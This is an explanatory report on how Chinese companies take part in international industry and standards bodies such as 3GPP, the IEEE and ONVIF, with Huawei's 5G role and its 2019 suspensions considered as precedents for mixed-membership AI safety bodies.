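# Chinese firms in global industry associations of other technology sectors as precedents for AI

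## What kinds of industry body are being compared?

International industry bodies are organisations through which companies, many of them competitors, do things they can't do well alone, such as agreeing on a technical specification or learning from one another's accidents. Chinese companies belong to such bodies alongside American and European ones in telecoms, chips, internet standards, cybersecurity, nuclear power, aviation and chemicals. A body has mixed membership if both Chinese and Western companies belong to it, directly or through their national associations.

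That arrangement has come under strain over the past decade. The US government has restricted exports to many Chinese technology companies, and officials in both countries increasingly treat telecoms, chips and software as matters of national security. Some associations kept their Chinese members with nearly no change. Others suspended them, or kept them but stopped bringing sensitive material to meetings.

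These cases matter to AI developers, who have begun to set up AI safety bodies through which they agree on safety practices, share information about risks or check one another's safety work. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by its member companies. People in the field look to older industries because those industries have already had to get rivals to talk about their failures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) points to aviation and nuclear energy for this reason. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) also found that researchers used both industries as models for reporting and investigating AI accidents and near misses.

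### What the bodies do

Some industry bodies write technical standards. A phone made in Shenzhen works on a network in Madrid because the makers of the phone and the network equipment followed the same specifications. Those specifications come from 3GPP, a partnership that dates from 1998. Member companies bring proposals to working groups, which present their results to a quarterly plenary meeting for discussion and approval. 3GPP issues the specifications in batches called releases. According to 3GPP's *Partners*, the specifications have no legal standing until regional standards organisations publish them as their own.

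Other bodies represent an industry to governments. For example, the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, argues about how much radio spectrum operators should get and on what terms.

A body can also audit or certify its members. Most large airlines belong to the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which runs a safety audit. Inspectors check an airline against a fixed list of requirements, and after the airline corrects any faults they find, IATA adds it to a public register.

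Peer review resembles an audit, but fellow members carry it out and it is kept private. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which nuclear companies created after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, sends experts from some members' plants to examine another member's. The team reports on strengths and areas for improvement and follows up two years later, according to WANO's *Peer review*. Teams visit each unit about every four years and have completed more than 1,000 reviews, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. The exchange stays between WANO and the operator because, according to Nuclear Engineering International, reviewers depend on what the people who run the plant day to day are willing to tell them, and those people may say less, and be less accurate, if outsiders can listen in.

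Finally, members of incident-sharing bodies tell one another about accidents, near misses, attacks or newly found flaws. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) connects the teams that deal with cyberattacks at companies, universities and governments, so a team that sees a new kind of attack can warn the others.

Few organisations keep to one of these jobs. IATA both audits airlines and lobbies governments. WANO conducts peer reviews and collects operating experience and quarterly performance data, but it does not advocate for the industry, according to *Our stakeholders*, a page from Nawah, a nuclear operator in the United Arab Emirates. Knowing that a body has Chinese members is therefore not very informative without knowing which of its activities they take part in.

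### Why the function matters

The functions differ in what a member could take from the body and use against other members. 3GPP publishes its specifications free of charge, as Digital Watch's *3rd Generation Partnership Project* notes, so an engineer in a working group mostly learns early what everyone will be able to read later. Learning early helps a company plan its products, and a company that shapes the text may come to own a standard-essential patent, which anyone who implements the standard must use and for which the owner can charge. But these benefits come from helping to write the specifications, and a rival would gain little by stealing the drafts.

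Sharing details of an unpatched software flaw is different, because a single disloyal recipient can use them to attack. Suppose a manufacturer discovers that an attacker can take control of its routers, and warns the other members of a security body some weeks before a fix is ready. The warning lets defenders prepare, but it also gives every recipient a working method of attack until customers install the fix.

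The other functions fall somewhere between. In a safety audit, the inspectors see a great deal but other members see only the result, so a rival learns almost nothing. Lobbying exposes negotiating positions, which are sensitive for only a few months. Peer review exposes much more, since outsiders walk through the plant and question the staff. It probably helps that a nuclear operator in Guangdong and one in Georgia sell electricity to different customers, so neither can gain much commercially from learning that the other has fallen behind on maintenance. AI developers, by contrast, compete worldwide for the same customers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" once participants fear a competitive disadvantage, a regulatory penalty or legal liability.

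If this reasoning is right, political rivalry should break up the sharing of software flaws well before it breaks up the writing of standards.

### What membership can mean

Industry bodies differ in who can join and how. According to 5G-ACIA's *About 3GPP*, a company must join one of seven regional standards organisations before it can join 3GPP. These include the China Communications Standards Association and the American Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions. In the World Semiconductor Council, where chip makers discuss trade policy, the members are the industry associations of the main producing economies, so a Chinese chip company takes part through China's association. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no members. People sign up to a mailing list or register for a meeting, and the IETF expects them to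 take part as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. This difference matters when a government restricts a company, because a body with corporate members can suspend that company's membership, while the IETF has no corporate membership to suspend.

Membership rights vary just as much. A member may have a seat at meetings, a vote, the chance to chair a group, access to drafts before publication, or only the use of a logo showing customers that it has signed up to a code of conduct. In 3GPP, regional partners set overall policy, "market representation partners" advise on what the market wants but have no authority to set standards, and observers are organisations that qualify to become partners later. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which is a standards body for AI agents and not a safety body, sorts its 305 members into tiers such as Gold, Silver and Associate. The Chinese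 financial technology company Ant Group joined as a Gold member in 2026.

Chairs are especially important because whoever runs a working group helps decide which proposals get time and when a discussion has reached agreement. A member's ability to vote can also depend on procedural rules. Stephen Hayes recalls in *Procedures for the New Age* that 3GPP members had to vote in person or give a proxy to someone attending, until electronic voting made this easier. That change makes membership more valuable to a company whose engineers can't get visas.

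So a company can formally remain a member after losing most of what membership provides. It may still be listed as a member but lose access to drafts, or it may lose its vote while its engineers continue to attend meetings.

### The law that applies to a mixed body

The best-known US restriction on Chinese technology companies is the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first published in 1997. At first it named foreign organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, according to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). The list operates under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial goods, software and technical information, including those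 with military uses. Each organisation's entry specifies which items covered by the EAR need a licence before anyone can send them to it. Some entries include every item under the EAR, and others a narrower range. The bureau usually reviews licence applications with a presumption of refusal.

An American company may deal with a company on the list and even buy from it, although the bureau regards any transaction as a red flag and advises caution. The EAR do not in themselves prohibit bank transfers, so a listed company can generally pay its dues and send its delegates. The Treasury's separate list of Specially Designated Nationals is much harsher, because it freezes assets and bars nearly all dealings.

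Industry bodies face a difficulty because telling somebody something can count as an export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a person releases technology through spoken or written exchanges with a foreign person, in the United States or abroad, and needs permission if exporting that technology would require it. Officials call a release within the United States a "deemed export" because the law treats the information as sent to the listener's home country. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed export*, guidance for its researchers, lists meetings, telephone calls and email among the possible routes.

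An American chip engineer who explains an unpublished manufacturing technique at a members-only meeting in Geneva may need an export licence if the group includes an employee of a listed Chinese company, even though no goods cross a border. The same material would normally count as published if the engineer presented it at a conference open to the interested public, with no limits on passing it on, and eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* places published technology outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also excludes fundamental research and information for a standards-related activity, an exemption that became important to Huawei. Information that doesn't meet the EAR's definition of "technology" is excluded too, so members can presumably share emergency contacts. Export law is therefore a greater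 concern for closed groups that trade unpublished technical details than for bodies that work in the open.

A listing does not automatically cover a company's separately incorporated subsidiaries, so an unlisted affiliate may be able to take part where its parent would face legal difficulties, provided it isn't acting as a front. When the US government listed Huawei in 2019, it also named 114 of the company's foreign affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) acknowledged that Huawei nevertheless continued to participate in many standards organisations. In September 2025 the bureau published a rule extending its controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations, then suspended it that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. A body that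 checks its members against the list today may have to check them again after the suspension ends.

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, applies to associations whatever their members' nationality. Rivals who meet regularly could use the meetings to fix prices or divide up customers, so associations keep those subjects off the agenda. Sharing safety information can raise the same concern if it reveals what a competitor plans to launch and when. The Frontier Model Forum designed its legal and technical arrangements for sharing information partly to comply with antitrust law. But competition law can also favour mixed membership, because a standards body that excludes a competitor of its members without good reason risks a legal complaint.

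Home-state reporting duties oblige a company to pass what it learns to its own government. China imposes one for software vulnerabilities, and Western governments also impose reporting duties. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these duties from voluntary sharing, which is continuous and moves information in several directions. Companies usually report because a particular event has triggered a legal obligation, and the information goes only to an authority. The forum argues that companies will rationally share less if taking part in sharing triggers a duty to report.

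In a body with both American and Chinese members, a company that receives information can also have a duty to report it to its government. An American company that tells a Chinese member about an unpatched flaw may in effect be telling the Chinese government, however trustworthy the Chinese member's engineers are. Chinese companies have reason to ask whether what they tell American members will reach Washington.

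### How far the comparison can go

There are few relevant bodies, and they differ in so many ways at once (what they make, who founded them, how much their members compete) that comparing them cannot isolate a single cause. Bodies that still have Chinese members are also easier to find, because they usually have a website and a membership list, while those that quietly dissolved or never admitted a Chinese company leave much less behind. Counting only the bodies that exist today therefore makes mixed membership look more durable than it is.

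Some favourite precedents are unusual even within their own field. AI researchers often admire the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the industry as "an unusually effective case" of self-regulation, but also stresses the enforcement that supports it. Federal regulators can revoke an operator's licence, and the industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to INPO members. In one case INPO got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damning information to the regulator. No regulator has that power over both Chinese and American companies, so an international AI safety body could copy INPO's inspections and still lack much of what makes operators act on them.

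## How did Huawei come to lead in mobile standards?

Huawei, a Shenzhen-based maker of phones and network equipment, submits more written proposals to the mobile standards body 3GPP than any other company. It reached that position mainly by paying for research years before each standard existed and sending engineers to argue for the results, which 3GPP's way of working rewards. Whether this makes Huawei the leader depends on how leadership is measured. Many Western officials also suspect that the Chinese government directs how Chinese companies behave in 3GPP, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

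### From an idea to a specification

3GPP divides its technical work among three groups. One deals with the radio link between phones and masts, a second with the core network and terminals, and a third with services and the design of the whole system. Working groups under them write the detailed standards.

Suppose a Huawei engineer finds a way for phones to use less power while they wait for data. Huawei first needs 3GPP to adopt a work item, which is the formal task of writing a feature into the specifications. At least four members must support the proposal, and 3GPP expects them to keep contributing to the work. Companies then send a working group written contributions, which may contain draft text, simulation results or objections to a competitor's draft. Delegates argue about these at meetings that usually last a week, and some of the bargaining happens outside the formal sessions.

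The working group tries to decide by consensus, which 3GPP (2026) defines in its working procedures as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This doesn't require unanimity. If a small minority won't give way, the chair can declare a "working agreement", and work continues on the majority's approach unless a member challenges it. A challenge leads to a vote, in which the majority's approach needs 71% of the votes cast. If it falls short, the group has to undo any changes based on it and resume seeking consensus.

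Such votes are rare. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists well over a hundred elections of officials between March 2021 and May 2025, but only 17 ballots on anything else.

3GPP freezes a release once it has all its planned features. After that, members can only correct the text, so manufacturers can safely build to it. The first 5G specifications came in Release 15, which 3GPP completed in 2018.

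### How a company gains influence

Under a consensus rule, a company needs delegates who can object, and at face-to-face meetings only those physically present can object or vote. A member that misses three of these meetings in a row loses its vote until its delegates have attended two more. Attending is expensive, since 3GPP's calendar for 2026 included meetings in Gothenburg, Fukuoka, Malta, Singapore, Prague and Calgary. *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), by the Washington think tank ITIF, puts the cost of taking part at around $300,000 a year per engineer.

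Delegates who bring draft text and simulation results also have an advantage over those who only comment, because the discussion starts from the draft. This favours companies with large research departments. Huawei's large customer base was another advantage. It held about 31% of the world market for telecoms equipment when ITIF wrote, and ITIF argues that a company of that size should be prominent in standards because it has the most money for research. No American company makes as broad a range of equipment.

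Chairs' influence is more procedural. They decide when to declare a working agreement or call a vote, and if a group has to choose between two options, they decide which one it votes on first. The order can determine the result, because the group votes on the second option only if the first gets less than 71% of the votes. Chairs have to be impartial, and a member who thinks a chair is biased can appeal to the coordination group where 3GPP's regional partners sit.

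3GPP members elect chairs by secret ballot for two-year terms. According to 3GPP's list of past officials, Georg Mayer, representing Huawei, became chair of the services and system group in March 2019 and won a second term in 2021. By then, the United States had put Huawei on the Entity List. Delegates from Western companies make up much of the electorate, so many of them probably voted for him.

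Companies can earn income from this influence through standard-essential patents. 3GPP's regional partners encourage patent owners to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, so owners can charge royalties but are not supposed to shut competitors out. The royalties can pay for research into the next generation of mobile technology.

### The contest over 5G channel coding

The best-known dispute over the 5G standard was about channel codes, which correct the errors that radio noise causes in transmitted data. The sender adds extra bits, calculated from the message by a rule the receiver also knows, and the receiver uses them to find and repair the errors. A good code needs few extra bits and little computing power.

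The American engineer Robert Gallager described low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes in the early 1960s. The sender adds extra bits to the data so that each of many small, overlapping groups of bits contains an even number of ones. If a group contains an odd number, the check fails and at least one of its bits must be wrong. Because each bit belongs to several groups, the decoder can compare the checks and revise its estimates of the bits until every check passes. It can do many of these comparisons at once, which makes LDPC codes well suited to large amounts of data at high speed.

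Polar codes are newer. Erdal Arıkan, a professor in Ankara, published them in 2009 and proved that, for a broad class of channels, they approach the theoretical limit of reliable transmission as blocks get longer. The encoder mixes the bits of a block so that, when the receiver decodes them one by one, some positions are almost perfectly reliable and others almost useless. The sender puts the message in the reliable positions and fills the rest with values the receiver already knows. Decoding this way is slow for long blocks, but polar codes do very well on short ones.

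In 2016 the radio working group called RAN1 had to choose codes for 5G mobile broadband. Qualcomm, the American chip designer, led support for LDPC, and Huawei led support for polar codes. A third camp wanted to keep the turbo codes used in 4G. In October the group chose LDPC for long blocks of user data. In November it extended LDPC to short blocks of user data and chose polar codes for the control channel, which carries the brief instructions that tell a phone when to transmit and on which frequencies. The division made technical sense, since control messages are short, and it was also a convenient compromise. Huawei lost the larger part of the contest, but every 5G phone needs both codes, so both camps could expect royalties.

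Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker that owns Motorola Mobility, first backed LDPC and later switched to Huawei's side. In 2018 Chinese internet users learned of the earlier choice and accused Lenovo of betraying a Chinese company. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, answered that Chinese companies had to stand together and "cannot be played off one another by outsiders". ITIF takes this to mean that Liu would follow the Chinese government's wishes. That reading goes beyond what he said, since he was defending Lenovo against a public outcry and the sentence doesn't mention the government.

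### What the counts measure

People who say that China dominates mobile standards usually point to leadership posts, contributions or patents. According to SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, Chinese organisations held 17% of the chairs and vice-chairs in 3GPP's technical groups in 2012, 19% in 2017 and 36% in October 2021. In October 2021 they held 20 posts, compared with 12 for the United States. Samsung held the most of any company, with seven, and Huawei had six.

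The growth has since stopped. In 3GPP's November 2025 list of officials, Chinese companies held 19 of the 56 posts (34%), or 20 (36%) if one includes Lenovo's Motorola Mobility. Huawei held four, Samsung six, and China's three state-owned network operators eight between them. Excluding Motorola, Chinese companies held a larger share of the vice-chair posts (14 of 38) than of the chairs (5 of 18). Most of these officials began two-year terms in 2025, so these numbers should have changed little during 2026.

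A post shows that other members trust a candidate to run meetings, or at least that nobody better stood. It says little about whose technology the group adopts. Contributions are closer to that, and here Huawei does lead. RCR Wireless' *Huawei, Ericsson, and Nokia are the most active companies contributing to 5G* gives figures from the consultancy ABI Research for 5G contributions that concern phones and other devices, about 80% of the total:

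| Company | Submitted | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 43,753 | 15,266 | 35% |
| Ericsson | 36,375 | 11,601 | 32% |
| Nokia | 23,112 | 7,553 | 33% |
| Qualcomm | 18,471 | 5,523 | 30% |
| Rohde & Schwarz | 2,192 | 1,758 | 80% |

A company can have a high approval rate without being the most influential in 5G. Rohde & Schwarz, a German maker of test equipment, probably has such a high rate because corrections to testing specifications rarely threaten other companies' interests. ITIF notes that some tallies count any edit to a text as a contribution, so a small correction can count as much as a new radio design. The results also depend on which data is used. In figures from 2019 that ITIF cites, Huawei again submitted the most contributions, but Ericsson had a higher approval rate, 34% against 30%. ITIF concludes that contributions are a rough guide to how engaged a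 company is.

Patent counts have a different weakness. Members declare patents they believe are essential, or potentially essential, to a specification, so a long list may include many that nobody needs. Depending on the method, analysts have put Huawei, Samsung, Qualcomm, Ericsson or Nokia first. SESEC mentions a ranking by patent impact in which Ericsson leads and Huawei comes fifth. ITIF reports that Qualcomm could collect royalties of up to $16.25 per handset and Ericsson $5, while Huawei expected to charge $2.50. These are asking prices for phones only, and companies often trade licences, but they suggest that Qualcomm's patents earned more than one would expect given that Huawei made far more contributions.

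The same caution applies to 6G. Xinhua's *China ranks among global leaders in 6G patent applications* (2026) reports that China has developed more than 300 key 6G "technology assets". But 3GPP hasn't yet finished a 6G specification, so no patent can be essential to one. Its groups have been studying what 6G should do and how to design the system and the radio link, according to TelecomTV's *Running towards Rel-19 freeze*. China Mobile's design institute chairs RAN1, the group responsible for the radio study. Samsung chairs the system design group, which has a vice-chair from Huawei. The first specifications are due in Release 21, which 3GPP does not expect to freeze completely before March 2029.

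### Do Chinese members act as a bloc?

Some fear that Chinese members support whatever the Chinese government prefers, even when another proposal is technically better. In 2020 a commission that advises the US Congress on China listed coordinated voting among its concerns, along with rewards for companies that submit many contributions. ITIF confirms that the Chinese government has subsidised work on standards and that its latest plan proposed more subsidies and prizes. Such payments encourage companies to inflate their contribution counts, which is another reason not to read much into those counts.

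Lenovo's change of sides is the main public example of bloc voting, but it only partly supports the fears about it. Chinese companies began on different sides, and polar codes weren't chosen for the data channel even after Lenovo switched. However, Chinese managers saw from the outcry what might happen to them if they backed an American proposal again, and that kind of pressure works without any instruction from Beijing. ITIF believes the episode also seriously harmed Huawei's reputation among other members.

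3GPP's rules also make it hard to win votes by numbers alone. SESEC counted 185 Chinese members out of 764 in October 2021, or 24%. If every member had voted, the Chinese members together would have been well short of the 71% needed to pass a proposal and somewhat short of the roughly 29% needed to block one. An actual ballot includes only members who attend the group in question, so the Chinese share could be larger. Elections are easier to swing because a simple majority decides the final round, but the secret ballot makes it hard for a government to punish a company for its vote.

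3GPP has tightened the rules further. A large company can register several subsidiaries as members, each with a vote, but since February 2024 a corporate group can cast no more than 16 votes in a ballot. Rules from 2025 limit how many of a working group's three leaders can come from companies based in the same partner's territory. Two may do so for up to four years in a row, unless nobody else stands. Chinese companies hold two of the three posts in three working groups.

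None of this rules out coordination. Members settle most questions without a vote, so a bloc could line up support for contributions beforehand and vote counts wouldn't show it. But American and European companies also look for allies before meetings, and state backing isn't unique to China. Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that South Korea's science minister asked major countries and international organisations to support candidates in that year's 3GPP elections. Samsung's candidate won the chair of the radio group. Most people would call the minister's request diplomacy. The evidence that China does something different in kind within 3GPP consists of one contested episode and a well-founded suspicion about the pressure its companies are under.

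### How Western governments have responded

ITIF advised the US government to pay attention but not to copy China's methods. It recommended tax relief for companies that spend on standards and more funding for research, and warned that a government committee to coordinate American positions would probably backfire. The 2023 US standards strategy was broadly similar, relying on research funding and participation by companies. The European Union went further in one respect, with a 2022 law that reserves decisions on standards requested by the European Commission for national standards bodies. Companies such as Huawei can therefore no longer vote on that part of the work of ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. The law does not affect decisions inside 3GPP.

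Congress has been more hostile. In September 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Futurewei, Huawei's American research subsidiary, accusing it of "capture of critical standards organizations". The committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat both signed the letter, which concerns the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the engineering association IEEE, the Internet Society and the Linux Foundation. Its most serious example is that a Futurewei scientist chaired the ITU group in which Huawei promoted New IP, a plan to redesign the internet's basic protocols. ITU study groups still rejected the plan in 2020. The committee demanded board minutes, organisation charts and an account of any research on 5G and 6G. It made no specific accusation about 3GPP, to which Futurewei belonged in 2021 through the American partner organisation, ATIS, according to ITIF.

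The Trump administration has concentrated on 6G. In December 2025 a presidential memorandum, *Winning the 6G Race*, made it US policy to advance American interests in standards bodies. In July 2026 the United States and 24 other governments issued the *Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security* (2026), led by NTIA, the US telecoms agency. Fierce Network's *US calls on allies to rally around 6G* describes a launch event where much of the talk was about "trusted" suppliers, meaning non-Chinese ones. India joined in September, according to The Pioneer's *India joins US-led initiative to develop secure 6G networks* (2026).

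The governments promised much less than the launch suggested. They agreed to name contact points, exchange findings, consider working with industry to shape 6G standards, and avoid duplicating the work of industry-driven bodies. They also stated that the initiative doesn't bind any government in its dealings with those bodies. NTIA has no seat in 3GPP. IEEE ComSoc's *How NTIA “Call to Action for 6G Leadership and Security” might influence* (2026) explains that the agency has to work through ATIS and American companies, and that the initiative cannot override 3GPP's process.

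Chinese commentators replied that exclusion had already failed. *Competition in the age of 6G* (2026), a commentary in the state-run Beijing Review, argues that China became a leading 5G power despite years of American restrictions, and that no small coalition can dictate global standards. In November 2026 Wen Ku, who chairs the China Communications Standards Association, said that unified standards from 3G to 5G had made equipment much cheaper, and that 6G should follow the same path. But in the 3G era China promoted its own standard, TD-SCDMA, alongside competing American and European ones, according to ITIF. China's support for a single standard has grown along with its companies' share of the patents in it, which may make that support more reliable.

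### Why no government has got Huawei removed

A government that wanted Huawei out of 3GPP would have trouble removing it. 3GPP is not a legal entity, and under its rules a company's membership ends if the company dissolves, or if it resigns or is expelled from the regional organisation through which it joined. Huawei has taken part through both ETSI and the China Communications Standards Association. If ETSI expelled it, Huawei could continue through the Chinese association, which has no reason to expel it too. The US government can't cancel a membership that a Chinese organisation grants. It can restrict what American companies tell Huawei, but it has since exempted most standards work from those restrictions.

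The six partners from outside China could try to change the rules by outvoting the Chinese one. Each of the seven has one vote in the coordination group, which can amend 3GPP's working procedures with 71% of the votes cast, or five out of seven. Since India joined the 6G initiative, all six have had home governments that support it, or in ETSI's case many that do. But these partners are industry organisations, and their members would bear the cost of a split. China had about 5.19 million 5G base stations by August 2026, and a Chinese association expelled or overruled on such a question could write a separate standard for that market. Ericsson, Nokia, Qualcomm and Apple would then have to design for two systems or give up sales.

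Even if Huawei were expelled, companies outside China would still have to license the Huawei patents that are essential to 5G. Expulsion might make the problem worse for new inventions, because 3GPP's members accept the patent policy of their regional partner organisation when they join. If Huawei belonged to none of these organisations, it would have made no such commitment for 6G.

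## What happened to Huawei's memberships when the US restricted it in 2019?

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List. Within two weeks several industry associations had taken Huawei off their membership lists or shut its staff out of technical work. Few ended its membership outright, and three that had dropped its name were listing it again by the end of May. Huawei mainly lost access to unpublished technical material, in one case for three years. The associations acted because they feared breaking US law. The US government then concluded that the law was driving American companies out of standards work, and spent five years rewriting it.

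### Why associations didn't know what the law allowed

Huawei took part in more than 400 standards organisations for information and communications technology, most of them based in the United States, according to *26 Consortia Request Department of Commerce to Exempt Standards Development* (2019), a post on a blog about standards. These organisations could keep Huawei as a member after the US added it to the Entity List, but sharing unpublished American technology with its engineers could now require a licence. An organisation, or any member company whose engineer shared such technology without a required licence, could face criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation.

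Published information is exempt from the restrictions, so each association had to judge whether its meetings were open enough to count as publication. This was hard for most of them because a typical consortium gives its finished standard to anyone who wants it, but only members can attend the working groups or see drafts.

The government partly eased the restriction almost at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019), which took effect on 20 May, allowed companies to deal with Huawei as necessary to develop 5G standards in a recognised international body. It gave eight examples, including the IETF, the GSMA and 3GPP, where Huawei was already a leading contributor. A separate clause let companies tell Huawei about security flaws in its equipment, provided this was part of the research that kept existing networks safe. But the licence was due to expire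 in August, and it didn't cover associations for memory cards or security cameras. Even associations with some connection to mobile networks couldn't tell which of their activities counted as 5G.

On 14 June, 26 consortia wrote to the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, asking for a permanent exemption for standards work open to anyone. They reported that some consortia had suspended Huawei and others had limited it to non-technical activities. They also warned that standards work would leave the United States, as the chip-design group RISC-V later did by moving to Switzerland.

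### The Wi-Fi Alliance, the SD Association and JEDEC

The Wi-Fi Alliance certifies that wireless products from different makers work together. In a statement dated 29 May 2019, it said that it had temporarily restricted Huawei's participation in activities covered by the US order but had not revoked its membership (Wi-Fi Alliance, 2019). Android Authority's *HUAWEI pushed out of Wi-Fi Alliance* (2019) had reported on 24 May that Huawei had temporarily lost its membership. Five days later, the same article announced that Huawei was back, because its name had reappeared on the Alliance's website. But the Alliance's statement gave no date for lifting the restriction, so the name's return doesn't show that Huawei's engineers were back in the working groups.

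Huawei could keep making Wi-Fi products throughout the restriction. It risked losing early knowledge of new Wi-Fi technology and the chance to influence it, but this would have hurt the company only if the restriction had lasted.

The SD Association, which sets standards for memory cards, removed Huawei from its public list of members and told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that it was complying with Commerce Department orders. TechNode's *Huawei shrugs off impact of losing access to standards setters* (2019) called this an expulsion. Huawei was back on the list by 29 May. The association told the Chinese news outlet Caixin that it had not suspended Huawei, but admitted limiting the company's role (Hou and Li, *Memory Card Industry Group Denies Suspending Huawei’s Membership*, 2019). Huawei told Android Authority that the association had temporarily modified its membership but never cancelled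 it (*HUAWEI was reinstated in the SD Association*, 2019).

These accounts are consistent if the association cut Huawei off from technical work, hastily removed its name and then restored it. An industry expert told Caixin that Huawei could still use SD cards in its devices but would have less say over future standards. Huawei had a fallback because some of its phones already used a memory card it had designed, although hardly any other company had adopted the format.

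On 17 May, one day after the listing, Huawei told JEDEC, which sets standards for semiconductors, that it was voluntarily suspending its membership until the US government removed the restrictions, according to a JEDEC statement carried by YugaTech. NDTV Gadgets reported that a Huawei executive, Frank Yang, was a vice-chairman of JEDEC at the time, so Huawei was also giving up a senior post. The suspension may have spared JEDEC from having to act against one of its own officers. By 29 May, JEDEC was listing Huawei as a member again. The restrictions were still in force, and neither side publicly explained the change.

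Huawei's supporters treated the return of its name to membership lists as a victory. The state-owned China Daily published *Global standard setting bodies repose faith in Huawei* (Cheng and Ma, 2019) two days after the Wi-Fi Alliance confirmed that Huawei's participation was still restricted. Huawei played down the losses in public but protested to many of the associations that had acted against it.

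### Why the IEEE barred reviewers but not voters

The IEEE, an engineering association incorporated in New York, publishes journals, holds conferences and writes technical standards. In May 2019 it treated Huawei's staff in opposite ways depending on which of these activities they took part in.

Under guidance that the IEEE issued on 22 May, people employed or paid by a listed company could remain members, attend open conferences and submit articles. They couldn't see other people's submissions, or act as editors or reviewers for them, until the IEEE had accepted the submissions for publication. This largely excluded them from peer review, which happens before acceptance. They also couldn't order an IEEE hat or coffee mug if it would ship from the United States.

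Huawei could still take part in IEEE standards work, although its engineers couldn't review colleagues' papers on the same subjects. The IEEE Standards Association announced on 23 May that listed companies could attend its public sessions, submit proposals, comment and vote. Because anyone who pays the fee can attend these sessions, the association considered what people said there already exempt as published information.

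This result follows from the law, which restricted sharing confidential material, such as manuscripts under review, but not drafts discussed at open meetings. Huawei therefore lost less over Wi-Fi than the headlines suggested. It continued to participate in the IEEE's 802.11 working group, which writes the technical standard that Wi-Fi products depend on, while the Wi-Fi Alliance was restricting it.

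On 2 June, after an eleven-day ban on reviewing, the IEEE (2019) replaced its guidance and restored Huawei's staff as editors and reviewers. The IEEE's president, Moura (2019), told members in *A message from the IEEE President* that the original restrictions were meant to protect volunteers from heavy penalties, and that talks with the US government had since clarified the law. South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees* instead stressed a strong backlash from Chinese scientists.

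Both explanations are probably true. Moura acknowledged that many members had objected, which gave the IEEE a reason to hurry, but it could hardly have reversed its decision safely until the US government told it that export controls did not apply to its publishing. It seems nobody had established this before Huawei's staff lost their role.

### ONVIF's three-year suspension

ONVIF writes standards that let one company's security cameras work with another's recorders and software. It had signed the consortia's letter in June, and Huawei remained a member through the summer. On 19 September 2019, ONVIF emailed its members to say it had suspended Huawei, and *ONVIF Suspends Huawei* (Honovich, 2019) published the text. Huawei lost access to members' forums, specifications, draft documents and testing tools, and its staff could no longer join committees or attend private events. ONVIF also asked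 other members to remove Huawei's staff from any email threads about unpublished technical matters.

ONVIF acted four months after Huawei was put on the Entity List. Its email mentioned only the list and its lawyers' advice, and it declined to explain further. The most likely cause of the timing is the Bureau of Industry and Security's extension of the *Temporary General License* a month earlier, in August 2019. With the extension, the Bureau added 46 more Huawei affiliates to the list and deleted the clause on 5G standards, on the grounds that existing law was enough. *Commerce Department Extends Waiver to US Companies for Limited Business with Huawei* (2019), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), described the deletion as generally in line with ANSI's own position, which relied on the exemption for published information.

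But the Bureau of Industry and Security had also posted guidance that was much more restrictive for members-only bodies. Its *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development Context* set out activities that required a licence if they involved disclosing controlled technology to a listed company. These included taking part in non-public working groups and giving access to documents in a closed online repository. ONVIF then removed Huawei from nearly the same activities. No public statement ties ONVIF's decision to the opinion, so the link is an inference from the timing and wording. FIRST, the incident-response forum, also suspended Huawei that September.

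ONVIF's suspension hurt Huawei more than the others did because it eventually stopped Huawei from registering new products. Huawei had 141 products that ONVIF recognised as conforming to its standards, and it was one of 26 full members among ONVIF's 491 members. To register a new product, a manufacturer has to test it with ONVIF's software. ONVIF released a new version of that software in December 2019 and concluded that giving it to listed companies would break the law. The old version was valid for three more months, so from 19 March 2020 Huawei could not register new products. The same applied to Hikvision and Dahua, two large Chinese camera makers that the US government had also listed.

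Suspension from ONVIF matters to a camera maker because buyers often specify ONVIF conformance in their tenders. IPVM (2020), a trade publication with a record of criticising Hikvision and Dahua, reported that ONVIF had deleted its public notice of the suspensions while its website listed the companies as active members. IPVM suspected that the companies had complained about losing tenders. ONVIF admitted that the deletion was "probably a bit drastic" and issued a new notice that referred to "restrictions" and named no companies. It maintained that the companies were still members and that it had suspended only their access to members' information. The listing was formally correct, but it would have misled buyers about whether the companies could certify new cameras.

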